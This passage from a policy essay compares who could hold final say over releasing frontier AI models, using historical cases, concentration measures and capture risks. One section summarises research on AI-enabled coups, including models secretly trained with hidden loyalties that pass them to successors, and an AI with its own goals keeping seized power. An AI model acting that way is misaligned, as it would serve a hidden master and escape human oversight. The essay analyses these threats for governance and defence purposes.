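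Several parties had some means of stopping the Panic of 1907. Treasury Secretary George Cortelyou put $25 million of public money into New York's national banks, but he had no authority to rescue a trust company. The banks' clearing house issued about $100 million in certificates that its members accepted from one another in place of cash. J. P. Morgan, a private banker, had less money than the Treasury and the clearing house combined, but the other bankers would follow his lead.

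Seventy-five years after Jackson's veto, the final say in the panic of 1907 belonged to Morgan, whom nobody had elected. On 22 October the Knickerbocker Trust Company closed after paying out $8 million in about three hours, because Morgan had declined to save it. The next day his advisers judged the Trust Company of America sound, and he organised loans for it. On 24 October he raised more than $23 million within minutes to keep the stock exchange open. He also arranged for United States Steel, a company he had put together, to buy a competitor whose shares a failing brokerage had used as security for its loans. President Theodore Roosevelt could have objected under antitrust law but agreed not to.

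A House committee led by Arsène Pujo investigated the power of the big New York bankers in 1912 and 1913. It found that people from Morgan's firm and four allied institutions held 341 directorships in 112 companies with combined resources of $22 billion. Congress passed the Federal Reserve Act in December 1913. The panic led to a lasting public power, as Higgs would predict, but it took six years, with a temporary currency law and a long official study in between. Bankers, including one of Morgan's partners, had a large part in the early drafting, so capture was a danger from the start.

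The opposing reading is that the United States suffered from bad banking laws rather than the lack of a central bank. Canada had no central bank until 1935 and came through the Panic of 1907 with much less trouble. Its banks had branches across the country, while American law kept most banks small and local. The Federal Reserve also did not end panics. About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, and Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963) that the Federal Reserve's mistakes made the Depression much worse. They thought the old system, in which banks jointly stopped paying out cash during a panic, would probably have saved more banks.

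This is a good argument against assuming that a public holder will be better than a private one, but it does not change the answer to who decided in 1907. Canada's example also adds an alternative that people can overlook when they argue over a central bank, which is to change the industry so that fewer emergencies arise.

### Derivatives between 1998 and 2008

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a borrower's ability to pay. It is "over-the-counter" when the two sides negotiate it privately instead of trading it on an exchange. In one such contract, the credit default swap, the seller collects a regular fee and promises to pay the buyer if a borrower defaults. Somebody has to decide how much money the seller sets aside to cover that possible payment.

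In May 1998 Brooksley Born, head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a paper on whether over-the-counter derivatives needed new rules. The Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission publicly objected the same day. They feared that raising the question would cast doubt on the legality of existing contracts. That October Congress barred her agency from acting for six months. In December 2000 the Commodity Futures Modernization Act removed most of the market from the agency's jurisdiction and stopped the states from applying their gambling laws to it.

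The total face value of over-the-counter derivatives grew from about $72 trillion in mid-1998 to more than $670 trillion in mid-2008. These figures exaggerate the money at risk, since the contracts were worth about $20 trillion in 2008. There were many customers, but a few dealers did most of the business. Five banks held more than 90% of the derivatives on the books of American commercial banks, and the dealers' trade association wrote the standard contract.

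The dealers and their biggest customers now decided how much to hold in reserve, and they decided badly. The insurer AIG sold protection on around $80 billion of securities, many of them backed by risky mortgages. Because AIG had an excellent credit rating, its customers often asked for no collateral at the start. When the rating fell in September 2008, they demanded billions at once. On 16 September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion, and the government took almost 80% of the company.

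Four days later the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy troubled assets. Its three-page draft would have barred every court from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. This was a clear example of a hasty request for power. Even in a panic, Congress did not pass the bill until 3 October, after adding court review, oversight bodies and an expiry date. Rules for derivatives followed in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, ten years after Congress had withheld the power to make them.

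The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in 2011 that the 2000 law was a turning point on the way to the crisis. Commissioner Peter Wallison dissented and blamed federal housing policy for the flood of bad mortgages. Without those mortgages, AIG's contracts would have been harmless. AIG also lost heavily on securities lending. Its existing federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, failed to see the danger, and Born's agency might have failed too. The case is strong evidence that control passed to a few dealers and then, in an emergency, to the Federal Reserve and the Treasury, but weaker evidence that giving Born's agency authority in 1998 would have prevented the crisis.

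### Encryption after the Clipper chip

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. Two federal agencies would each store part of every chip's key, and police with legal authority to tap a call could obtain both parts.

Nobody had to use the chip, but the government hoped that its own purchases and its limits on exporting strong encryption would make it the standard. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how a user could bypass the access mechanism, and hardly anyone bought the chip. In 1997 a House committee approved a bill that would have required encryption sold in the United States to allow government access, but Congress never passed it. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the export limits.

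To see who gained control, we have to separate two decisions. The first is who can read a particular message. Anyone with a cheap computer could now run strong encryption without permission, which did disperse control over this decision. But most people didn't bother, and for years they left their email in readable form on the servers of a few large companies. Encryption became common when companies built it into products people already used. In 2016 WhatsApp finished encrypting the messages of its billion users so that the company itself could not read them.

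The second decision is which design those billion people use, and the power to make it stayed concentrated. Apple's executives decided for iPhones, and WhatsApp's executives decided for WhatsApp messages. In February 2016, the FBI asked a court to make Apple help unlock a dead terrorist's phone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after paying someone else to break into the phone.

The government also kept more access than its defeat in Congress suggests. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a National Security Agency programme that spent about $250 million a year on weakening commercial encryption and similar work. Supporters of mandated access have a fair point that an agency doing this in secret is harder to check than one that has to show a warrant. They also have a fair point that encryption shields criminals from lawful searches, although the FBI admitted in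 2018 that it had greatly overstated the number of phones it could not open.

Still, withholding looks better here than in the two financial cases. A store of everyone's keys would have been a prime target for spies, and for any government that wanted to read its opponents' messages. The power was also never granted hastily in a crisis. Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for mandatory access to encrypted messages, but he dropped the idea within weeks. Congress greatly expanded surveillance that autumn without requiring such access.

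### How far three cases can take the argument

These cases are famous, two of them because they ended in disaster. If we look for examples of withholding by starting with financial crises, we will find only cases that ended in one. Historians write less about the times a legislature withheld a power and little happened. We can't tell from three cases chosen this way how often each result occurs, and we can't test what would have happened if Born had been in charge in 1998.

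Encryption and the Panic of 1907 are enough to show that withholding a power does not always concentrate it or always disperse it. They also suggest looking at what someone would need in order to use the power. Encryption spread widely because the method was public and cheap to use. J. P. Morgan's power to rescue banks did not spread, because it required a great deal of money at short notice and the trust of other bankers. A frontier model whose developer guards the weights is closer to Morgan's case, since training a rival takes enormous computing power. If the developer publishes the weights, the model becomes more like encryption, though running a large one is still expensive.

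### Who would settle the release of a frontier model

In the running example, the decision is whether to release a particular finished model, either for sale or for use inside the company that made it. If Congress withholds the veto, the developer is the obvious one to decide. Inside the company, the board can usually overrule the chief executive, and whoever controls the votes can replace the board.

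The government can stop the developer without a safety law. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the Commerce Department used an export-control letter on 12 June 2026 to forbid foreigners from accessing two Anthropic models without its permission. Anthropic disabled both models, and the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Opponents of the veto therefore cannot assume that withholding it would keep the government from intervening.

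Suppliers and investors also belong on the list, and one company can be both. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) reports that Amazon was Anthropic's largest investor, with $13 billion committed, and its main supplier of computing. Amazon's chief executive had warned officials about one of the models shortly before the June order. A warning like that is influence over a decision, not the final say, but a supplier that shut off the servers would come much closer to having the final say.

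Some candidates have authority over a different decision from the one in question. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) compares AI developers with deployers, the organisations that use a model in their own work, such as banks and hospitals. He argues that the deployer should have the final say over a consequential action, such as a change to a live computer system, because it knows the circumstances and bears the consequences. But a hospital that refuses to use a model cannot keep it off the market, and Wang accepts that there is still a strong case for controlling the most dangerous capabilities before they reach deployers.

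The fourth step is to find out who could overrule private auditors, even if they may look independent. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative that is hostile to his plan, says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. An auditor whom the client can ignore or replace does not have the final say, however good its work. An auditor might have the final say if the law forbade a release without its approval.

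Congress could also make the decision itself. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently. A ban would end case-by-case permission, but somebody would still have to judge whether a given model was superintelligent, and we would need to find out who that would be.

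| Candidate holder | Means of settling a release | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator with a veto | Legal: refuses permission | Courts, Congress |
| Courts without a regulator | Legal: order a halt or award damages | Higher courts, the legislature |
| Frontier developer | Physical: controls the weights and servers | Its board and controlling shareholders, or a government |
| Federal government without a safety law | Legal and financial: export controls, emergency powers, procurement | Courts, Congress |
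| American states | Legal: their own statutes | Courts, Congress |
| Foreign governments | Legal: close their markets or direct their own developers | Seldom anyone outside the country |
| Suppliers and large investors | Physical and financial: cut off computing or money | Courts enforcing a contract, or a rival supplier that steps in |
| Private auditors | Legal, if a law or contract requires their approval | The client, unless the law prevents it |
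| Deployers | Physical: keep the model out of their own work | Nobody, within their own work |
| People who run open-weight models, whose weights are public | Physical: have their own copies | Hardly anyone, once copies have spread |

Most of these candidates can only say no, but the developer and anyone who already has a copy of the weights can also say yes. If Congress withholds the veto, the developer's approval stands unless one of the others has a reason to object and the means to do it in time.

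## How to measure concentration risk across different holders

The final say over a frontier model could rest with an agency, a company's board or anyone with a copy of published weights, among others. These holders are so different that an analyst needs a common measure to tell which carries the least concentration risk. Wang includes "anti-concentration" in his criteria for comparing developers and deployers, but he uses it to call for extra scrutiny, not to measure concentration. Economists have a more exact tool, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures how far a few firms dominate a market.

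### Why market share is the wrong measure

To calculate the index, one squares each firm's percentage share of the market and adds up the results. Five frontier developers with shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10% score 2,250:

30² + 25² + 20² + 15² + 10² = 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250

A firm with the whole market gets the maximum score of 100², or 10,000. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, which the five developers already do. But a single regulator with a veto would score 10,000, so the comparison would strongly favor opponents of the veto.

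However, the calculation leaves out courts, elections and force. The regulator scores 10,000 even if a judge can overturn its refusals within a week and voters can replace the government that appointed its head. If five warlords divided a country's soldiers in the same proportions as the developers divide the market, that country would score 2,250. If an elected government then disarmed the warlords, the score would rise to 10,000, even though almost everyone would be safer.

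Market share is also a poor guide to a developer's power. If a developer keeps its best model for internal use, that model adds nothing to its share. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) distinguishes economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power, and market share captures at most the economic kind. The index is still useful for one purpose, judging roughly whether dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere.

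### Pettit on private and public domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, offers a way to judge companies and governments by the same standard. He defines freedom as not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one. If every door in front of you is open but a doorkeeper can shut any of them whenever he likes, you can go where you want only because he lets you. Pettit calls this domination, even if the doorkeeper never shuts a door.

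Private domination comes from other individuals or from bodies they form, such as companies and churches, and public domination comes from the state. Pettit wants the state to protect people from private domination, but he recognises that a state strong enough to do so is probably strong enough to dominate them. The case for withholding safety powers is mostly about public domination.

Pettit recommends similar remedies for private and public domination. Against private domination, he recommends criminal law, lawsuits, and rights that help weaker people protect themselves, such as the rights to divorce and to join a union. Against public domination, he recommends elections, limits on officials, and the freedom to challenge decisions through the courts, the media and street protest. If these work, someone who loses out from a law can attribute the loss to bad luck rather than a hostile government.

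A holder's good record is therefore weak evidence of safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains that on this view the aim is to make a master less of a master, by curbing his arbitrary power or making people less dependent on him, rather than to make him kinder.

Simpson (2017) objects to the theory in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, arguing that a people strong enough to resist its government must also be strong enough to dominate any individual. Pettit replies that the people could muster that strength only for complaints against the government. As this dispute illustrates, whoever can overrule a holder also has power. Niko Kolodny doubts that non-domination should be so central to political thought, but one can use Pettit's tests without accepting that freedom is the most important political value.

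### Five questions for every holder

Since domination comes in degrees, it makes sense to ask how much of it each holder could exercise. Five questions cover the main differences.

| Question | Answer that suggests low risk | Answer that suggests high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: how many people must cooperate for the holder to act? | Many, and any of them can refuse | One person with obedient software |
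| Contest: who can contest its decisions? | Outsiders who can see the evidence and appeal to an independent body | Only people the holder can dismiss |
| Exit: who can leave? | Nearly everyone affected, at little cost | Hardly anyone |
| Harm: how much harm would abuse do? | One firm loses some sales | The holder gains control of a government |
| Reversal: how hard would it be to undo? | A court can restore the old position | The abuse disables the courts and elections that could undo it |

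The questions about contest and exit correspond to the two ways of reducing a holder's domination over others. The question about cooperation is about whether the holder could carry out an abuse at all. The questions about harm and reversal are included because domination can be minor. An official who can refuse a fishing licence on a whim dominates the angler but doesn't threaten the republic.

A formal right to object does not show that people can contest a decision in practice. In Komesar's model of participation, people seldom use a right when the effort and expense outweigh what they stand to gain. They may also lack the facts they need. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, examines American courts that consult a commercial program, COMPAS, about a defendant's risk of reoffending. The courts are public and independent, and defendants can appeal, but they are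 poorly placed to challenge the result because they cannot inspect the program. Rost therefore rates their protection from domination as "strained", the second-worst of four grades.

Rost compares six arrangements for governing AI, including developers' voluntary commitments. Public justification and protection from domination were more consistently weak across the six than the ability to correct an AI system. He designed the questions and gave all the ratings himself, and he presents the pattern as a hypothesis for others to test.

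Whether exit is possible also depends on who is trying to leave. A hospital can change its AI supplier, but if a criminal used a model to empty someone's bank account, the victim has no contract with the supplier to cancel. She can, with great difficulty, escape her government by moving to another country, but moving will not protect her from a model that criminals can use anywhere.

### How AI could remove the need for cooperation

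In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp seized Berlin with mutinous troops and declared himself chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and workers across the country went on strike. He gave up within five days because he could not govern without the cooperation of many people besides the soldiers.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems could fight, administer and plan as well as people, a small group could seize power without persuading many others to help. The report describes three ways this might happen.

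A leader could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. A president who automated the army might order it to ignore an election result, and there would be no soldiers to refuse.

The loyalty could also be secret. Someone at a developer might train a model to appear to serve its users while actually serving him. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. The army might then buy the models without knowing whom they would obey in a crisis.

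Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable systems. A chief executive could set a huge number of copies to work on hacking, weapons design or political strategy before anyone outside the company had a comparable model. The power to block internal use might stop this, but it would do little to constrain a president who controlled both the regulator and an automated army.

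The more people a plan needs, the more likely it is that someone will block it. Suppose a plan fails if anyone involved refuses, and each person independently has a 5% chance of refusing. With 100 people, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. With five people, it is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Real refusals are not independent, because leaders choose loyal followers and replace those who object, and one refusal may encourage others. These figures therefore overstate the protection that comes from needing more people, but the difference between five people and a hundred is still large.

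A reader commenting on the version of *AI-enabled coups* posted on the forum LessWrong argued that plotters would have to trust the AI, and could not easily use other people to control it while it seized power for them. If the AI had goals of its own, it might keep the power. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it does little to protect everyone else.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, checking them for secret loyalties and sharing access to powerful systems among several bodies. An AI system that refuses unlawful orders could replace the check provided by soldiers who refuse them. But if one executive can retrain the system without anyone else's approval, that executive can remove the check alone. The analyst therefore has to count the people who can change a system as well as those who can use it, in both governments and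 companies.

### The trade-off between disorder and dictatorship

The five questions describe one holder at a time. Legislators also have to decide how far to strengthen the state to restrain private power. *The New Comparative Economics* (Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, 2003) treats this as a choice between two kinds of loss, disorder and dictatorship. Disorder is the harm private parties do to one another through theft, fraud, negligence or monopoly. Dictatorship is the harm done by the state and its agents, including harm that private parties do through the state, as when a regulator helps established firms keep out competitors. If a developer captured an AI regulator, the resulting harm would therefore often count as dictatorship.

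The institutional possibility frontier shows the least disorder a society can achieve for each level of dictatorship. Let *D* be the loss from dictatorship and *f*(*D*) the smallest loss from disorder that is possible at that level. The best institution minimises the total loss:

*L*(*D*) = *D* + *f*(*D*)

If the frontier is a smooth curve that gets flatter as *D* rises, total loss is lowest where *f*′(*D*) = −1, unless one of the extremes is best. Society should therefore strengthen the state until one more dollar of loss from state abuse would prevent only one dollar of private harm. Strengthening it further would increase total loss.

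Djankov and colleagues compare four ways of controlling business, using the sale of company shares as an example. The figures in this table are invented.

| Way of preventing fraud | Loss from dictatorship | Loss from disorder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private ordering: sellers protect their reputations | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Courts: cheated investors sue | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Regulation: an agency sets and enforces disclosure rules | 12 | 14 | 26 |
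| State ownership: the government sells all new shares | 30 | 8 | 38 |

Regulation does best here. But if more corrupt officials raised the loss from dictatorship under regulation from 12 to 20, regulation's total loss would be 34 and courts would do better. The same society might sensibly regulate one industry and leave another to the courts. Djankov and colleagues think the case for regulation is strongest where the parties are very unequal, as when an injured worker faces a large company.

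The four options for AI follow the same order. Developers' voluntary commitments are private ordering, and negligence suits by people whom AI has harmed rely on courts. The safety powers, from requiring disclosure to halting training, are regulation. If a government built all frontier models itself, that would be state ownership. Some options combine these, such as a law that sets testing standards and lets injured people sue a developer that violates those standards.

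Some choices fall short of the frontier. If a government stops a model with an export-control order when a safety law could have provided the same protection with less room for favouritism, the order brings more dictatorship than the law would have, without reducing disorder any further. Djankov and colleagues note that price controls can increase both losses, because officials set prices for political reasons while customers queue and pay bribes.

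Their framework needs adapting to measure concentration risk. Most disorder, such as ordinary fraud, gives nobody lasting power, so an analyst should count only the disorder that does. The framework also classes every private abuse as disorder, which works for a dishonest seller of shares but works badly for a company that ends up governing people. A veto that stopped such a company might both reduce disorder and prevent something indistinguishable from dictatorship.

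### Two ways out of the corridor

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier, examines the same two dangers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The paper uses a theory from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), which compares the strength of the state with the strength of society. A state much stronger than society becomes despotic, while one too weak to keep order is effectively absent. Liberty survives in a corridor between the two, where the state and society are each strong enough to check the other.

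*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to rate countries on these two scales. In its ratings, China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 leave the corridor on the despotic side, the Democratic Republic of the Congo has a persistently weak state, and Britain and the United States end up inside the corridor. These ratings are an unreliable test of the theory, since it is presumably in the models' training data, but they help illustrate the categories.

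Bullock, Hammond and Krier argue that AGI could push a free society out of the corridor in either direction. It could give the state far better means of surveillance and control, or make companies and other private groups so capable that the state loses its authority over them. They also worry that automation inside government could replace officials who can hesitate over an unfair case or refuse an unlawful order with software that may do neither.

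In the corridor, the state and society can grow stronger together, so the trade-off need not be fixed. For example, a legislature could create a veto and also give judges and its own committees enough technical staff to challenge the officials who use it. Withholding the veto, however, does not preserve the current balance if the companies' power is growing quickly.

### Is state coercion different in kind?

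Many libertarians would object to putting a state and a company on the same scale. A company can refuse to deal with you, but a government can fine you, imprison you or send soldiers to your house. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a millionaire employer has much less power over him than the lowliest official who wields the state's coercive power. On this view, a regulator's veto poses a kind of danger that no developer's decision could.

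The facts behind the objection are mostly right, and the five questions cover them. People can leave a company more easily than a country, and a government with an army can do more harm than a company without one, so a state may do worse on exit and harm. But the objection holds only if even a great deal of private power is less dangerous than a little state power.

A private company can acquire the powers of a state. The East India Company began as a trading business, and by the early nineteenth century it ruled much of India with an army of about 200,000 soldiers. Anyone who objects that it had become a state by then is accepting that the danger depends on what an organisation can do, not on its legal form, which is why we should ask the same questions of every holder.

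In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek made an exception for the owner of the only spring in an oasis, who could coerce the people who depended on it merely by refusing to sell them water. No frontier developer was in that position in 2026, because customers could choose among several. A developer would be much closer to it if its systems became indispensable and had no close rival.

State coercion also remains if Congress withholds the veto. In a 1923 article, the legal economist Robert Hale pointed out that private bargaining power depends on property rights, which the state enforces. If an employee published a model's weights against her employer's wishes, the courts would take the employer's side and the police might arrest her. The state would then be using force to protect the developer's final say. Protecting a company's property still differs from telling the company what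 to do with it, but both rely on state force.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a tentative note from a research organisation, has arguments for both sides. It considers a scenario in which the first project to build AGI gains such a lead that it becomes a world government in practice. A private company is the least likely to do so, because its government has far more hard power and can monitor the company and seize control of it. This supports Hayek's ranking. But if a company did succeed, corporate governance would have to control political power. Nobody has tested it for that purpose, whereas democratic government has had a long trial. The company's chief executive might outwit the board or ignore it.

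Forethought also expects that a government would hastily step in before a private project went that far. A private lead could then leave the state holding the power that libertarians fear most.

A comparison of risks cannot answer one version of the objection, which is that coercing a peaceful developer is wrong even if it would make everyone safer from concentrated power. This is a different argument from the claim that a regulator would abuse its power, and it would also rule out aircraft inspections.

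The objection also shows that if the president can dismiss the head of the agency, the analyst should assess the harm a veto could do in combination with the president's other powers. The same applies to a developer whose owner also controls a news network or a satellite fleet.

### Where the scores cannot be added

If an analyst rates each holder from 1 to 4 on every question, with 4 as the worst, adding up the ratings can mislead, because the numbers only put the answers in order. Suppose one holder gets 3 for contest and 3 for exit, while another gets 1 and 4. The totals are 6 and 5, so the first looks riskier. If the analyst had labelled the worst answer 10 instead of 4, the totals would be 6 and 11, and the second would look riskier, even though neither holder had changed.

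Even with proper measurements, analysts should multiply the chance of abuse by the harm it would cause, because adding the two gives a meaningless number. A 50% chance of losing $2 million is an average loss of $1 million, and a 1% chance of losing $1 billion is an average loss of $10 million.

The questions also overlap. A company takes complaints more seriously from a customer who can leave, so an analyst who gives full credit for both exit and contest may count one advantage twice. A terrible answer on reversal can also make good answers to the other questions worthless, because a holder that can abolish elections and close the borders can remove the rights to contest and leave that made it look safe. Rost likewise treats failing any one of his six tests as a distinct defect, even if the arrangement passes the other five.

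Adding a regulator's score to a developer's also doesn't give the risk of having both. If the regulator can veto releases, the developer can release a dangerous model only if the regulator allows it, but the regulator can wrongly refuse a release on its own. The combined risk depends on the type of abuse and on whether the two would collude.

A holder that does at least as well as another on all five questions, and better on at least one, still carries less concentration risk, provided the questions cover what matters. In other cases, the analyst has to say which question she gives most weight and why, so that someone who disagrees can see where to object.

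## What a regulator or a court would do with the power

An agency with a veto cannot train its own models, so an official who wanted lasting power would have to use the veto to bargain with companies. He might let them know that they would get approval sooner if their chatbots spoke well of the president.

An official could threaten a developer without refusing its application. If a new model would earn the developer $1 billion a month, a three-month delay would cost it $3 billion, and it would have no refusal to appeal. The legislature could set a deadline after which the model counts as approved. But an agency with too few testers would miss deadlines and let dangerous models through, so the deadline is safe only if the legislature also pays for enough staff.

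The five questions about concentration risk give mixed answers for such an agency.

| Question | An American agency with a veto | What would make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Testers, lawyers and the agency's head all take part in a refusal | The head can overrule the staff, or software replaces them |
| Contest | The developer can appeal, but most outsiders never see the test results | The agency keeps its evidence secret, or judges defer to it |
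| Exit | A developer can leave only by moving abroad and giving up American customers | Other countries copy the agency's refusals |
| Harm | One refusal delays one model | The president controls the agency and combines the veto with other powers |
| Reversal | A court or a new government can allow the model | A rival has taken the market by then |

The agency does best on reversal, because a developer can release a model the same day a court overturns a refusal. A mistaken approval can be impossible to undo, but without a veto the developer could have released the model anyway. A careless agency would therefore usually leave the public no worse off than having no agency, unless people trusted a model more because officials had approved it.

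### Capture and protection for incumbents

The policy analyst Dean Ball made an early and detailed case against a central AI regulator in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He starts from public choice economics, which studies an agency as a group of people with their own incentives. On this view, companies can capture an agency without bribes, because officials who deal with the same companies week after week, and know less about the technology than those companies do, come to defer to them.

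People who want regulation share this fear. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called President Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. AI companies were involved early. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, discussed licences for frontier models three years before Amodei proposed his veto. Three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They may have written in good faith, and they conceded that regulators could overregulate and stifle innovation, or move too slowly.

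Regulatory capture can concentrate power by removing rivals. Suppose approval costs $50 million per model in tests and paperwork. A company that spends $10 billion a year on research would spend 0.5% of that amount to get one model approved, but a startup with $200 million would spend a quarter of its money. If fewer rivals survive, customers will find it harder to leave the companies that remain.

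The usual reply is to exempt small companies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that rules tied to computing power would affect only a few companies, once or twice a year, because nobody else can afford a frontier training run. He expects governments to raise the computing threshold over time.

Ball doubts that thresholds can keep up, because the frontier moves so fast that a threshold meant to cover only the largest companies will soon cover much smaller ones. Belfield's own figures support this argument. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. In 2026, the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's sample legislation would therefore cover a model trained with half the computing power of a three-year-old model.

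Ball would rather regulate companies than models, an approach that would also cover the models companies keep for internal use. A threshold based on a company's spending does this, and it goes out of date more slowly than one based on FLOP. But no threshold protects a company just above it from a captured agency, which could leave every startup alone and still favor the largest developer over the third largest.

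Ball thinks technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. He worries more about other groups that stand to lose business to AI, such as schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies. A general regulator would give them a single place to lobby. They might persuade it to require, for example, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly instead of passing them to an agency that claims to be merely technical.

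In Komesar's terms this is minoritarian bias, and it could make AI slower and more expensive for millions of people. But most of this harm is not concentration risk, because a rule that protects lawyers' fees does not put lawyers beyond challenge. A narrow purpose also helps, because the legal profession has little to gain by lobbying an agency that may consider only dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. This limit fails if the statute uses the term "unacceptable risk" and leaves officials to decide what that means.

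### Officials who know less than the companies

Ball's practical objections concern competence. He argues that nobody can govern advanced AI without using it, and government agencies are slow to adopt new technology and often short of money. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, for example, has enforced limits on AI chip exports since October 2022. Both parties supported the policy, but in 2025 the bureau still had outdated computer systems and too little funding. Ball also expects companies to be wary of sharing commercial secrets with a regulator that might use them in an investigation.

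He acknowledges that the British and American AI safety institutes had by most accounts hired able staff. He also admits that capture and special pleading are likely under any approach to regulating AI, including the competing private regulators he prefers.

These are good reasons to expect a weak regulator, but a weak regulator is unlikely to be tyrannical. Officials who cannot understand the tests will mostly approve what the developers send them, which is close to what would happen if Congress withheld the power. An incompetent agency could still be dangerous, though, because officials who can't judge a model on its technical merits may judge its developer on politics instead.

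Congress could charge developers for each review so that the agency doesn't depend on the annual budget. The Food and Drug Administration has collected fees from drug companies since 1992, which now pay for most of its work on drugs. The fees protect the FDA when Congress provides too little money, but they also give its managers a reason to keep the companies happy.

### Political misuse and the limits that might stop it

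American television stations need licences from the Federal Communications Commission. In September 1972, while The Washington Post was investigating the Watergate burglary, President Richard Nixon told aides that the paper would have trouble renewing its stations' licences. Around the new year, several groups, some of which included Nixon's political allies, challenged the licences of two stations the Post's company owned in Florida. The company's share price fell sharply, and it spent more than two years and over $1 million defending the licences.

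The company kept both licences and the paper kept reporting, so the procedure withstood the threat. But the threat was still expensive, and television was only part of the company's business. A frontier developer that depends on one approval for most of its revenue might give in.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues favoured using control over AI chips to govern AI, but similarly warned that badly designed controls could harm privacy and the economy and centralise power. Their recommended safeguards included leaving small-scale computing alone, reviewing the controls regularly and giving the people affected procedural protection. Like Anderljung and colleagues, they were writing before any Western regulator had enforced such powers against a frontier developer, so they could only guess which safeguards would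 work.

Published reasons make misuse harder because rivals, journalists and judges can compare one decision with another. They could see, for example, if the agency blocked one company's model for a flaw it had excused in another's. But an agency cannot publish reasons that would reveal how to make a biological weapon, and an official with something to hide can claim that the reasons for a decision are too dangerous to publish.

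Court review has the same weakness. In 2012 President Barack Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to give up wind farm projects near a naval base in Oregon. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that the government had violated the company's rights by not showing it the unclassified evidence or letting it respond. But the statute barred the court from reviewing the president's judgment that the wind farms were a threat.

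Even without such a clause, judges are reluctant to second-guess technical forecasts. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that courts should be at their most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its expertise. A forecast that a model could help terrorists is that kind of prediction. Review is also slow. The appeals court took until 22 months after the president's order to rule for Ralls. The legislature could require a ruling within weeks and give judges their own technical advisers.

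An expiry date makes the legislature vote again, though the vote may be a formality. In 2001 Congress set an expiry date for sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. One of the other two, which the National Security Agency had used to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk, lapsed in 2020. An expiry date works better if, before the vote, someone outside the agency must report on how the agency has used the power.

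All these limits could fail at once if one party controlled the presidency and Congress and was willing to ignore the courts. But even without a safety law, such a government could stop a company, so the veto would add less to its power than to that of a government that obeyed the law.

### Blocking models and building them

A veto is a separate proposal from having the government run the only advanced AI project, which is what many people who fear a central AI authority imagine. Belfield, for example, expects that regulators might in time approve training runs in advance, as they approve rocket launches, and decide whether high-risk models may be released. He separately explores a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs with companies. Only the joint project would put the government in charge of building frontier models.

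Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) compares a joint arrangement, a single Western project to build AGI, with several competing projects.

A single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any one of several projects, and no competitor would have the expertise and the motive to expose its wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public, because no rival could win customers by selling better ones. It would also probably work more closely with the US government, so the two would be less able to check each other. Hadshar and Davidson think someone could more easily give a single project's AI systems a secret loyalty without anyone noticing.

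The other effects are less clear. A single project would end the race between Western companies, but regulation could also slow that race, and competition can encourage safety as well as haste. China might respond by speeding up. Stealing the model weights would probably be harder with a single project, but thieves would have more reason to try because the weights would be more valuable.

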